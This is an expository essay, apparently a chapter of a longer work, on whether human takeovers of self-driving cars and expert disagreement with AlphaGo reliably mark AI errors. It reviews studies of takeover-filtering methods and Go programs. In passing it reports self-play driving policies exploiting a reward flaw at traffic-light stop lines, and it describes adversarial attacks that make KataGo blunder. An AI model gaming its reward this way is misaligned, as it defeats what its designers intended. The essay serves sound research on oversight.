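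Some of the drivers interviewed wanted the car to do something wrong. Many Americans roll slowly through stop signs, which is illegal, and FSD Beta did the same until the US road safety regulator intervened. Some users then complained that the car stopped for too long. One used FSD Beta less for that reason, and another often took over at busy intersections because the car hesitated. A training algorithm that treated such takeovers as signs of the car's errors would teach it to roll through stop signs again.

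The drivers also described plain errors, such as running red lights, swerving toward a neighboring car and entering the oncoming lane. Some took over only because they were in a hurry or felt like driving. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of their interviewees were men. They didn't count how many takeovers each reason caused, so the interviews show that people take over because a car drives differently than they would, but not how often.

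*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) reports similar findings from a questionnaire. All 17 drivers would have been more satisfied with fewer interventions, and most intervened when they were unhappy with what the car was doing. In one example, the driver pressed the accelerator on a winding road, a takeover that reflects a preference for more speed.

### What the cars were doing before takeovers

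In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains video and vehicle signals from 10 seconds before to 10 seconds after each takeover.

In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning (4,192 clips), changing lanes (2,581) or stopping for a traffic light, stop sign or similar control (3,090). These drivers mostly took over to go where they wanted or to handle something the system wasn't built for. A training algorithm that penalizes the step before each takeover, as RLIF does, would often penalize the car for following its lane correctly.

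Wang and Zhou set these clips aside and analyzed 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another car. The sorting was imperfect. When team members relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time.

They then asked whether drivers are more likely to take over when the car approaches the one ahead differently than a person would. Their measure starts with looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. A car that is 40 meters behind another and closing at 2 meters per second has a looming of 0.05 per second, so it would hit the other car in 20 seconds if neither changed speed.

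To find out how people respond to looming, Wang and Zhou fitted a simple braking model to 822 stretches of manual driving just after takeovers. In this model, a driver brakes twice as hard when looming doubles, and also brakes harder at higher speeds. For each moment before a takeover, they simulated the preceding second with the modeled driver in control, starting from the automated car's actual position and with the car ahead moving as it really did. Excess looming is the car's actual looming minus the modeled driver's, or zero if the car's was lower.

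Suppose the car in the example doesn't brake. One second later, the gap is 38 meters and looming is 0.053 per second. A modeled driver who had slowed the approach to 1.5 meters per second would have a gap of about 38.2 meters and a looming of 0.039. The excess looming is about 0.013. In the main sample, 90% of values were below 0.015.

Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 31%. This estimate controls for the current closing speed, looming and several other factors. So at equal urgency, drivers were more likely to take over if the car had just braked less than the modeled driver would have.

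However, excess looming added little to the prediction of takeovers. Wang and Zhou measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a moment just before a takeover than to a moment without one. Their model scored 0.756 without excess looming and 0.765 with it, where random guessing scores 0.5. A more flexible model that used the car's recent motion, without reference to human braking, predicted takeovers about as well. The drivers may therefore have been reacting to some other feature of the approach. The modeled driver may also brake more firmly than people usually do, because it was fitted to drivers who had just decided to take over.

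### Is late braking an error?

A car that brakes later than a person would isn't necessarily driving badly. If it is closing on an obstacle at 10 meters per second, it must brake at about 0.8 m/s² to avoid a collision if it starts braking 60 meters away, and at 2.5 m/s² if it starts at 20 meters. Both are well within what a car can do. A system that always brakes in time at 20 meters gives a less comfortable ride, but it can be just as safe if the car behind has room.

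But a driver supervising that system doesn't know whether it will brake. If it hasn't started braking at 20 meters and the driver needs another second to respond, 10 meters are left and the driver must brake at 5 m/s². The interviewee who was "pretty sure" the car would stop likewise described having little room left to act by the time it was clear whether it would.

In the recordings, taking over didn't end the danger at once. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the one ahead, the time margin fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average margin was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

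Late braking can therefore be an error in a supervised car but a harmless difference in one that drives alone. The value of an action depends on who will act next, as in AggreVaTe, which scores a learner's action by how well the expert does afterward. A company that trains an unsupervised car on takeovers from supervised ones will teach it to leave time for a human to intervene, even though no human will be supervising it.

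Some of the late braking would probably count as a failure in any car. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases of rapid closing, and in 97 of them the car ahead was visible on video but missing, delayed or inconsistent in the recorded signals. They couldn't tell which component was at fault.

The 323 cases belong to a set of 749 that they called safety-critical. A case entered the set if it met any one of nine criteria. Four of these select roughly the most extreme 2% of takeovers on some measure, such as how fast the steering wheel turned, so they would have selected cases even if every takeover had been gentle. The proportion 749 out of 16,446 is therefore not a rate of dangerous takeovers.

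Neither the interviews nor the recordings show how many takeovers were needless, because nobody saw what the car would have done next. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates what the car would have done by simulating the few seconds after a takeover as if the operator hadn't intervened (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). Engineers change the software if the result shows that it could have done better. The simulation starts from the real behavior of everyone on the road, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene, but it can only estimate how other people would have reacted.

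### Training on every takeover

The simplest way to use takeovers is to assume that the overseer was always right. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA. Its overseer was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator. PDM-Lite took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering command differed from the car's by more than 0.2.

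The car's policy first learned to imitate PDM-Lite's actions during these takeovers. A second stage of training then labeled PDM-Lite's action as better than the policy's own choice and made the policy more likely to take PDM-Lite's action. A difference in steering was enough to cause a takeover, so this training was partly a penalty for deviating from PDM-Lite.

After four rounds, the policy's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 61.82 to 71.39, and the share of routes it completed successfully rose from 25.35% to 40.83%. PDM-Lite scored 96.25 and succeeded on 83.49% of routes, so the policy's choice was probably rarely better when the two differed. A deviation penalty does little harm when the overseer is that much better. Liu and colleagues didn't test it with an overseer closer to the policy's own level.

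### DRARL: discarding takeovers when nothing unusual happened

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to exclude what they call casual takeovers, in which the driver intervenes although the policy hasn't failed. They look for the cause of a takeover in the behavior of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

The method uses a prediction model trained on the traffic from the policy's own training. For each nearby road user, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the real position had a probability below 0.01% under this forecast, the road user did something that was rare or absent in that training. The method searches back from the takeover for the first such moment. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it. Otherwise, it builds a simulation around the unusual behavior and trains the policy in it.

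In one test case, a pedestrian who would normally have yielded sped up instead. In another, a vehicle overtook the car and cut in sharply. After training on fewer than 5% of the cases of each type, the policy handled 82% of test cases with pedestrians or cyclists and 81% of those with overtaking vehicles. A policy trained directly on replays of the takeovers handled 55% and 58%. When Zhou and colleagues picked the starting moment at random instead, the policy became too cautious and got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases.

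The evidence that the method recognizes casual takeovers is weaker. It classified 92.5% of 2,400 test frames correctly, but these frames came from ordinary driving in which nobody had taken over. Zhou and colleagues assumed that any takeover there would have been casual. The test therefore measures how often the method finds something unusual in normal traffic (7.5% of the time), but not how well it separates real casual takeovers from justified ones.

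DRARL takes unusual surroundings, rather than unusual actions by the car, as its sign of error. A car that behaves oddly in ordinary traffic is therefore not penalized, because DRARL discards the takeover. But it also discards the takeover when a car heads for the curb on an empty road, since no other road user did anything strange. Zhou and colleagues justify this choice by noting that most policy failures involve moving objects. That may not hold for other fleets. In the takeover logs that Ren and colleagues collected from cars in three Chinese cities, described below, navigation problems were the largest group, at 35.8%, and a car can miss its turn without anyone around it behaving unusually.

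### RoG-DAgger: checking whether the car could still brake

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, filter takeovers by simulating their alternative. They also worked in CARLA, with an expanded version of PDM-Lite as the overseer. A takeover happens as follows:

1. The policy drives until the overseer predicts a collision and calls for emergency braking.
2. A short simulation, usually of two seconds, tests whether full braking on the current path would avoid the collision. If it would, the policy stays in control.
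3. If braking isn't enough, the program tries swerving, in steps of 20 centimeters up to 3 meters. At junctions, it also tries slowing to half or a quarter of the current speed.
4. If one of these plans works and the collision is close enough, the overseer takes over and carries it out. If none works and the collision is less than a second away, the overseer brakes as hard as possible.

To compare this trigger with others, Zhong and colleagues recorded the policy driving without preventive takeovers and noted when each trigger would first have fired. Two of the alternatives react to disagreement. One fires when the policy steers differently from the overseer, as in TakeAD, and the other fires when the overseer brakes but the policy doesn't. A third fires when there would be a collision if everyone kept their current speed and direction. The braking and constant-speed triggers come from TakeVLA,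 a later method that also trains on the moments before a takeover.

The recordings contained 276 episodes that ended in a collision and 699 that didn't. A trigger was on time if it first fired within two seconds before the collision. In the table, precision is the share of activations in the collision episodes that were on time, and recall is the share of collisions for which the trigger was on time. The last column is calculated from the published counts and includes the collision-free episodes.

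| Trigger | Precision | Recall | Collision-free episodes in which it fired | On-time share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different steering | 0.14 | 0.14 | 618 of 699 | 4% |
| Overseer brakes, policy doesn't | 0.05 | 0.05 | 660 of 699 | 2% |
| Collision at constant speed | 0.51 | 0.50 | 416 of 699 | 20% |
| Simulated braking (RoG-DAgger) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 204 of 699 | 42% |

The steering trigger fired in 88% of the episodes in which the policy avoided a collision without help. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the rate of needless takeovers, although the figure is for a program rather than human drivers. Some of those 618 activations may have been responses to other mistakes, such as leaving the lane. Even so, disagreement with a very good driver was a poor predictor of crashes.

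The simulated braking trigger still fired in 29% of collision-free episodes and never fired in 56 of the 276 collision episodes. Some of the missed collisions involved open car doors, which stick out beyond the boxes that represent vehicles in the simulator. Zhong and colleagues therefore collected a second dataset in which the overseer took over only after an actual collision or traffic violation.

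Waiting for clear evidence of danger also leaves little time to avoid a crash. Delaying takeovers by 0.3 seconds raised collisions with the road user that had caused the alarm from 11.1% to 28.0%, while earlier takeovers brought no clear benefit. Such crashes do no harm in a simulator, but a safety driver on a real road can't wait until braking is no longer enough.

Zhong and colleagues trained a baseline with TakeVLA's triggers and the standard PDM-Lite overseer, but without TakeVLA's reinforcement learning stage. The baseline collected about 168,000 samples, roughly three times as many as RoG-DAgger. Nearly half came from moments when the overseer braked and the policy didn't.

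| Test | Original policy | Baseline | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short routes, driving score | 85.07 | 87.61 | 90.11 |
| Short routes, success rate | 67.27% | 67.38% | 73.29% |
| Long routes, driving score | 22 | 36 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar scenarios, success rate | 55.0% | 58.3% | 63.0% |

The trigger wasn't the only difference between the two methods, but other experiments suggest that it mattered. The baseline's score didn't improve when it was given RoG-DAgger's overseer. RoG-DAgger's success rate on short routes fell by 7.7 percentage points when the data collected with the new trigger was removed, and most of that gap remained when both versions trained on the same number of samples.

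The filter determines when the overseer corrects the policy, but the policy still learns by copying the overseer, which can teach it the wrong action even when the takeover was justified. In the last second before a collision, 45% of the standard PDM-Lite's plans would still have led to a crash in the simulation, compared with 31% for the expanded version.

RoG-DAgger's trigger also counts only collisions as errors, and its short simulations assume that other road users don't react to the car. In the earlier example of a left turn with a 1-in-100 chance of a crash, the trigger would usually detect no error. All of these results come from a simulator with a programmed overseer that reads the exact positions of the road users in the policy's field of view, so they show how to filter a program's takeovers rather than a person's.

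### Learning from real drivers who intervene late or needlessly

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 real takeover segments from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Its premise is that drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes too late. Copying a needless correction discourages a good maneuver, and copying a late one teaches the car to react late.

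Their method doesn't sort the takeovers into needless and justified ones. For each moment before a takeover, it looks for a better path than the one the car actually took. There are 134 candidates, each covering the next six seconds:

- the path recorded in the log, which combines the car's driving before the takeover with the driver's correction after it;
- five versions of the driver's correction, moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds;
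- the 32 paths that the car's own policy proposed;
- three random variations of each of those 32 paths.

If a driver swerved around a street cleaner two seconds too late, one candidate plan is to make the same swerve two seconds earlier. The policy's original plan also remains a candidate, in case the takeover was needless.

A neural network called the scorer then ranks the candidates. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this training signal gets a tenth of its usual weight, and a second signal lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives.

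The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only if its score is more than 0.1 higher. Scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 0.1 means that the scorer assigns the candidate about 1.1 times the recorded path's probability of being the right choice. With this margin and the six-second limit, the method replaced 34% of the targets before takeovers. When Ren and colleagues removed both restrictions, the method replaced 78%, and the policy drove slightly worse.

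The result was tested in scenes reconstructed from other takeover logs. A run counted as a success if it passed automatic checks, including those for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and curbs.

| Situation | Original policy | Copying the takeovers | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
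| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junctions | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turns | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All 587 cases | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying the drivers helped overall, so most of the takeovers probably contained something useful. It made the car slightly worse in two situations, by about five cases for cut-ins and one for passing obstacles. Ren and colleagues also trained a scorer on the assumption that the recorded takeover path was always better than the policy's plan. The resulting policy succeeded in 76.31% of cases, while the full method succeeded in 81.39% of the same cases.

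The scorer's weakness is that it treats every recorded path before a takeover as undesirable, even when the driver had no good reason to take over. In the earlier example, a car slows near a parked van because it has detected someone's feet. If the driver impatiently takes over, the scorer learns to rank the recorded path, including the sensible slowing, below the alternatives. The policy's own plan to slow down is among the candidates, so it may still win. But if no candidate wins by more than 0.1, the target remains the recorded path, and the policy learns to copy the impatient driver.

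Ren and colleagues had no labels showing which takeovers were needless, so they couldn't check how often this happened. Their separate test of the scorer measured how closely its choices matched human driving, which rewards conformity. The success rates are better evidence because they depend on whether the car hit anything, not on how closely it drove like a human. But the other vehicles in the reconstructed scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

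### Cars that never learned from human drivers

Filtering matters most for a policy with many unfamiliar habits, and some driving policies now learn without any human examples. In self-play, copies of one policy drive many cars in a simulator and learn from rewards for goals such as reaching a destination without crashing. According to *SPACeR* (2025), the earlier system Gigaflow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. The policy in *TerraTransfer* (2026) learned from maps, without recorded trajectories or human actions.

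Such a policy can learn things that human recordings rarely show. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a policy in a car that starts close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained to imitate experts drifts off the road. Expert drivers don't often get that close to the edge, so their recordings contain few recoveries. This is a single illustrated case, but it fits the reason Ross and colleagues gave for inventing DAgger.

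Self-play may not be the important part. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy that controlled up to eleven cars at once drove about as well as one that controlled a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. Both learned through reinforcement learning.

Learning without human examples also produces real mistakes. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, handled intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic light stop lines. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to make room, which copies of the same policy may do more reliably than human drivers.

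Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can teach cars conventions that work well among themselves but are incompatible with people. They add a small penalty for deviating from 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Driving correctly on a road shared with people requires some conformity to how they drive.

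A safety driver in one of these cars would probably take over often, both for ignored stop signs and for maneuvers that were merely strange, and the filters would struggle to tell these apart. RoG-DAgger's simulated braking would miss a car running a stop sign on an empty road, though its separate check for traffic violations would catch this. Because the simulation assumes that nobody else reacts, it could detect a car that relies on others to make room, but it could also flag an ordinary merge. DRARL bases its model of normal traffic on the policy's own training, so after self-play it might classify human driving as unusual and count even needless takeovers as failures of the policy.

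## AlphaGo: moves that looked wrong and moves that were wrong

After a takeover in a real car, nobody can see what the car would have done next. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules decide who wins and anyone can replay a game from any position. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. Experts took one of its moves in game two for a mistake, but the move turned out well, unlike several moves in game four that looked wrong and were in fact mistakes.

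### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three main neural networks:

- A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. Its first choice matched the human's move in 57% of test positions.
- A second policy network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It beat the first network in more than 80% of games.
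- A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, using 30 million positions from games that the second network played against itself.

Training penalized the first network for deviating from human players' moves and the second for losing. Agreement with humans was still a useful target early on. Among networks that only imitated people, those that matched human moves slightly better played much better.

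To choose a move in a real game, AlphaGo also searched ahead by simulating many continuations. In each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of $Q(s,a)$, the average result of that move so far, and a bonus $U(s,a)$. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, wrote the bonus for AlphaGo's successor as

$$U(s,a)=c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

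where $N$ counts how often the search has tried a move, $c$ is a constant, and $P$ is the probability that a policy network gives the move. AlphaGo's own bonus was nearly the same. When the simulations end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

In AlphaGo, $P$ came from the network trained on human games, so the bonus pulled the search toward familiar moves. The stronger self-play network did worse in this role. The 2016 paper suggests this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

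This pull fades as the search continues. If all moves look equally good, a move that humans would play with probability $P$ gets its first trial after roughly $1/P$ simulations, which is about 10 for a 10% move and about 10,000 for a one-in-10,000 move. Suppose results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the familiar moves average 0, and $c=1$. If the rare move scores +0.05 on its first trial, the search immediately prefers it and will eventually choose it if the result holds up. The conformity threshold from the first section doesn't fade, because a penalty for corrections stays the same however good the action proves to be.

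But if that first trial comes out at −0.05, the search won't try the move again until it has run about a million simulations. A rare move whose merit only shows several turns later can therefore go unexamined for a player's entire thinking time.

### Move 37

On move 37 of game two, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, far from the edge. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* reports that one commentator double-checked his screens for an error before saying, "I think we're seeing an original move." In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

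Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, told Google Arts & Culture that the program calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. That figure is a model's prediction rather than a count of real games, and a model trained to predict common moves may be inaccurate about very rare ones. But it does show that the search chose the move even though the model rated other moves as much more likely.

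The win is weaker evidence for Move 37 than it may seem, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might well have won this one with an ordinary move. An Younggil, a professional who analyzed the game, called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought that control changed hands several times before the endgame. To measure the move's true error, someone would have to compare its chance of winning with that of the best alternative. Hassabis's account of how the stone helped later is stronger evidence than the result, but it's still a judgment made in hindsight.

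In the same game, AlphaGo's move 167 looked to commentators like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. People often judge who is ahead by the margin, so an overseer who scored each move by the points it gained would have penalized AlphaGo for playing safely. The move was unfamiliar because AlphaGo and the commentators measured success differently.

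### Game four

AlphaGo was ahead in game four when Lee wedged a stone between two of its stones on move 78. Another professional, Gu Li, called it a "divine move" and said he hadn't foreseen it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives move 78 a one in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37.

Hassabis, who led DeepMind, posted during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, in reply to Lee, but hadn't detected it until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported his explanation that he meant the output of the value network, which was "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87." AlphaGo had therefore overestimated its chances of winning for eight moves. It then played a series of very bad moves up to move 101. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* said reporters at the match thought some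 of its moves looked more like mistakes than strategies. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Aja Huang, a member of DeepMind's team, explained more fully that June that the program hadn't predicted Lee's move and that its policy network had failed to guide the search to the right continuation. After DeepMind patched the weakness, AlphaGo kept its advantage in the same position. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) also found that KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. So Lee's move probably worked only because AlphaGo answered it badly.

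The human data may have contributed through the search formula. Before move 78, the bonus did little to direct AlphaGo's search toward a reply that humans almost never play. A long search had overcome this bias for Move 37, but the same bias may have led AlphaGo to overlook Lee's move. DeepMind's account is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate the human data as the cause.

### Telling the two apart during the game

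Someone watching the match in Seoul couldn't have told the good surprises from the bad ones by how rare they were. Move 37 and Lee's move 78 had the same estimated probability, and an unfamiliar move from AlphaGo could be a strong one, as in game two, or a mistake, as in game four.

AlphaGo's own estimate of its winning chances would have only partly helped to distinguish moves that looked wrong from moves that were wrong. In game two, Hassabis said, the estimate was high from the midpoint on, while professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. In game four, the estimate had collapsed by the time AlphaGo played most of the moves that looked absurd, so someone who saw both would have had good reason to call those moves errors. But at move 79, where the real damage began, the estimate was still about 70%. A high estimate isn't evidence that a move is sound if the same misjudgment produced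 both.

An independent expert would have been better, but in 2016 no other program was close to AlphaGo's strength. Even a version that ran on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Human professionals could explain some of its moves afterward, but even DeepMind wasn't always sure whether a move was a mistake. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early move in game five that seemed to be a mistake but might have been "creative and effective." Elsewhere, Hassabis called AlphaGo's early play in that game a bad mistake. AlphaGo won the game, but that didn't settle whether the move was a mistake.

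The most direct check would have been for a program to play many games from the position before Move 37, one set with that move and another with the move the commentators expected. If the true winning chances were 55% and 50%, about 1,600 games with each move would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. AlphaGo's successor generated 4.9 million games in about three days during its first training run. At that rate, 3,200 games would take about three minutes.

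This test has a weakness that also matters for AI training. If the program plays both sides, it may never find a reply such as Lee's move 78. The replays will then support the program's mistaken estimate, with very little random error. Adding different opponents, including people, makes the test more trustworthy but slower.

### A stronger player that agrees less with experts

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games, starting with random moves and playing against itself. Training adjusted its network to predict how often the search had tried each move and who eventually won. The network's move predictions therefore moved toward the program's own improved choices instead of toward a fixed human reference.

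The training also guarded against neglecting unlikely moves. At the start of each search, 25% of the weight in $P$ came from random noise. With 362 possible moves, counting a pass, this raised a move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000 on average. The noise was uneven, so some unlikely moves got a much larger boost. The search could still reject these moves if they turned out badly.

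For comparison, Silver and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero, trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. They tested both on games between human professionals. The table also includes a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

| Measure on professional games | Trained on human games | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Larger AlphaGo Zero, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice matches the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
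| Error in predicting the winner (mean squared) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

Within 24 hours of starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero beat the player trained on human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Yet its network agreed with professionals about 5 percentage points less often than the network trained on human games did. A trainer who scored the two networks by how often they disagreed with experts would have preferred the weaker one.

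This comparison is the clearest evidence from Go that disagreeing with experts is not the same as being wrong. Both networks had the same design and faced the same professional positions, and game results measured their strength separately. The second row also supports this, because the network that matched fewer of the professionals' moves was better at predicting which professional would win, although the paper's main text contradicts its table on this point.

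The table doesn't show that disagreement is a sign of skill either. The larger version was stronger than the smaller one but agreed with professionals slightly more often. Many positions also have several equally good moves, so a mismatch may not matter. The match rates describe what the networks would choose without searching, while the games measured their strength with search.

AlphaGo Zero's opening play shows both kinds of disagreement in a single training run. It discovered several corner sequences that professionals use. After 10 hours it favored a weak corner move, which it later dropped because the move lost games. By 47 hours it most often played a corner invasion common among professionals, then came to prefer a variation that humans hadn't known. An overseer who penalized every unfamiliar corner move would have suppressed the weak move sooner, but would also have suppressed the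 good variation.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and included some hand-designed features. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. The human data may have held Master back, but the other differences make it impossible to say by how much.

### Blunders that an amateur would notice

Self-play can also leave a very strong program with bad habits that nothing in its training corrects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. It practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how the copy would reply to a move. The adversary didn't learn to play Go well in general.

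The attack steers KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and that its estimated chance of winning stays high many moves after the loss has become irreversible. The adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move, and it could win even when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

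These positions are unfamiliar to KataGo, which usually plays against itself, but they aren't hard for people. Anyone who has learned the trick can explain to a novice how to defend against it. An amateur watching KataGo ignore the threatened ring would be right to object. Penalizing KataGo for deviating from the amateur's judgment would correct a real error that KataGo's own value estimate wouldn't reflect.

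Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Practice on known attacks.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from positions based on the attack. The original adversary stopped working, but a newly trained one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.
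- **Repeated attack and defense.** The researchers trained an adversary, then trained KataGo against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries. A new one still won 81% of games when the program used 512 simulations per move, after less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program.
- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Cyclic attacks beat that too.

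The new attacks changed details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these variations subtle and about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs didn't apply what they had learned from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may settle on a flawed rule for judging which groups are safe and never face an opponent that exposes the flaw.

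They also found another kind of attack, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It plays as though it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. The adversary won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched longer, so in this case more search did correct some of the error. The defenses made attacks harder at high search levels, but none stopped a newly trained adversary.

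### What human players learned

Experts' sense of what looks wrong can change. Fan Hui said that AlphaGo's style had freed human players from tradition and let them think differently about the game. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked for this change in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move against the one a superhuman Go program would have chosen. Human moves improved after such programs appeared. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves tended to be better than earlier novelties.

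In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such knowledge directly to four chess grandmasters. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess as well as Go. They extracted patterns from its network that were rare in human games and kept those that another network could learn from examples. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

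Both studies use a program's choices as the standard of quality, so they show that experts can learn to agree with a strong program. This helps an overseer because it reduces $p_u$, the chance of correcting a good unfamiliar action. The chess study included only four grandmasters, so it can't show how common this ability is. Neither study tests whether the players became better at spotting the program's errors.

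A match in July 2026 suggests how learned trust can affect judgment. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, against KataGo. He lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move, then won the next two, according to a South Korean newspaper report (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). In China, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that when an AI starts a fight or leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are now almost certain that it has a follow-up prepared, so they tend to avoid fights with it.

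That assumption is usually sensible, and it's the opposite of how the commentators reacted to Move 37. But KataGo also leaves an endangered group alone when it falls for the cyclic attack. An overseer who has learned to trust the program might let that blunder pass, although an amateur less impressed by the program would catch it.

### Why Go is an easy case

The rules of Go define success, so a trainer can reward winning without asking anyone whether the moves looked reasonable. A self-driving car has to balance safety, progress and comfort, and people disagree about how much each should count. Go's rules also let a program simulate the result of any move exactly, while a driving simulator has to estimate how a pedestrian would have reacted or whether a road was slippery.

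Mistakes in training are also harmless in Go. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and could lose as many games as learning required. A robot or a car can't explore that freely outside a simulator, so a deviation penalty helps prevent harm there, a role it doesn't have in Go.

Finally, Go has two players with opposite interests, and neither needs the other's cooperation, so Lee's confusion about Move 37 did not hurt AlphaGo. In a game where players must form alliances, a brilliant move may fail just because the other players can't make sense of it.

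## Diplomacy and chess: when staying close to human play helps

At a four-way stop, where every road into a junction has a stop sign, American drivers usually go in the order they arrived. Self-driving cars trained by self-play might settle on a different order. Jacob, Wu and colleagues use this example in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) to argue that self-driving cars should follow the human convention.

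Suppose two cars meet and each follows either rule A or rule B. If they follow the same rule, both get through, which is worth 1. If they follow different rules, they get stuck or nearly collide, which is worth 0. Among cars that all use rule B, following B has a true error of zero. Among human drivers, 95% of whom use rule A, following A is worth 0.95 and following B is worth 0.05, so following B has a true error of 0.9. Departing from human convention can therefore be an error in itself, because the value of an action depends on what the other drivers do.

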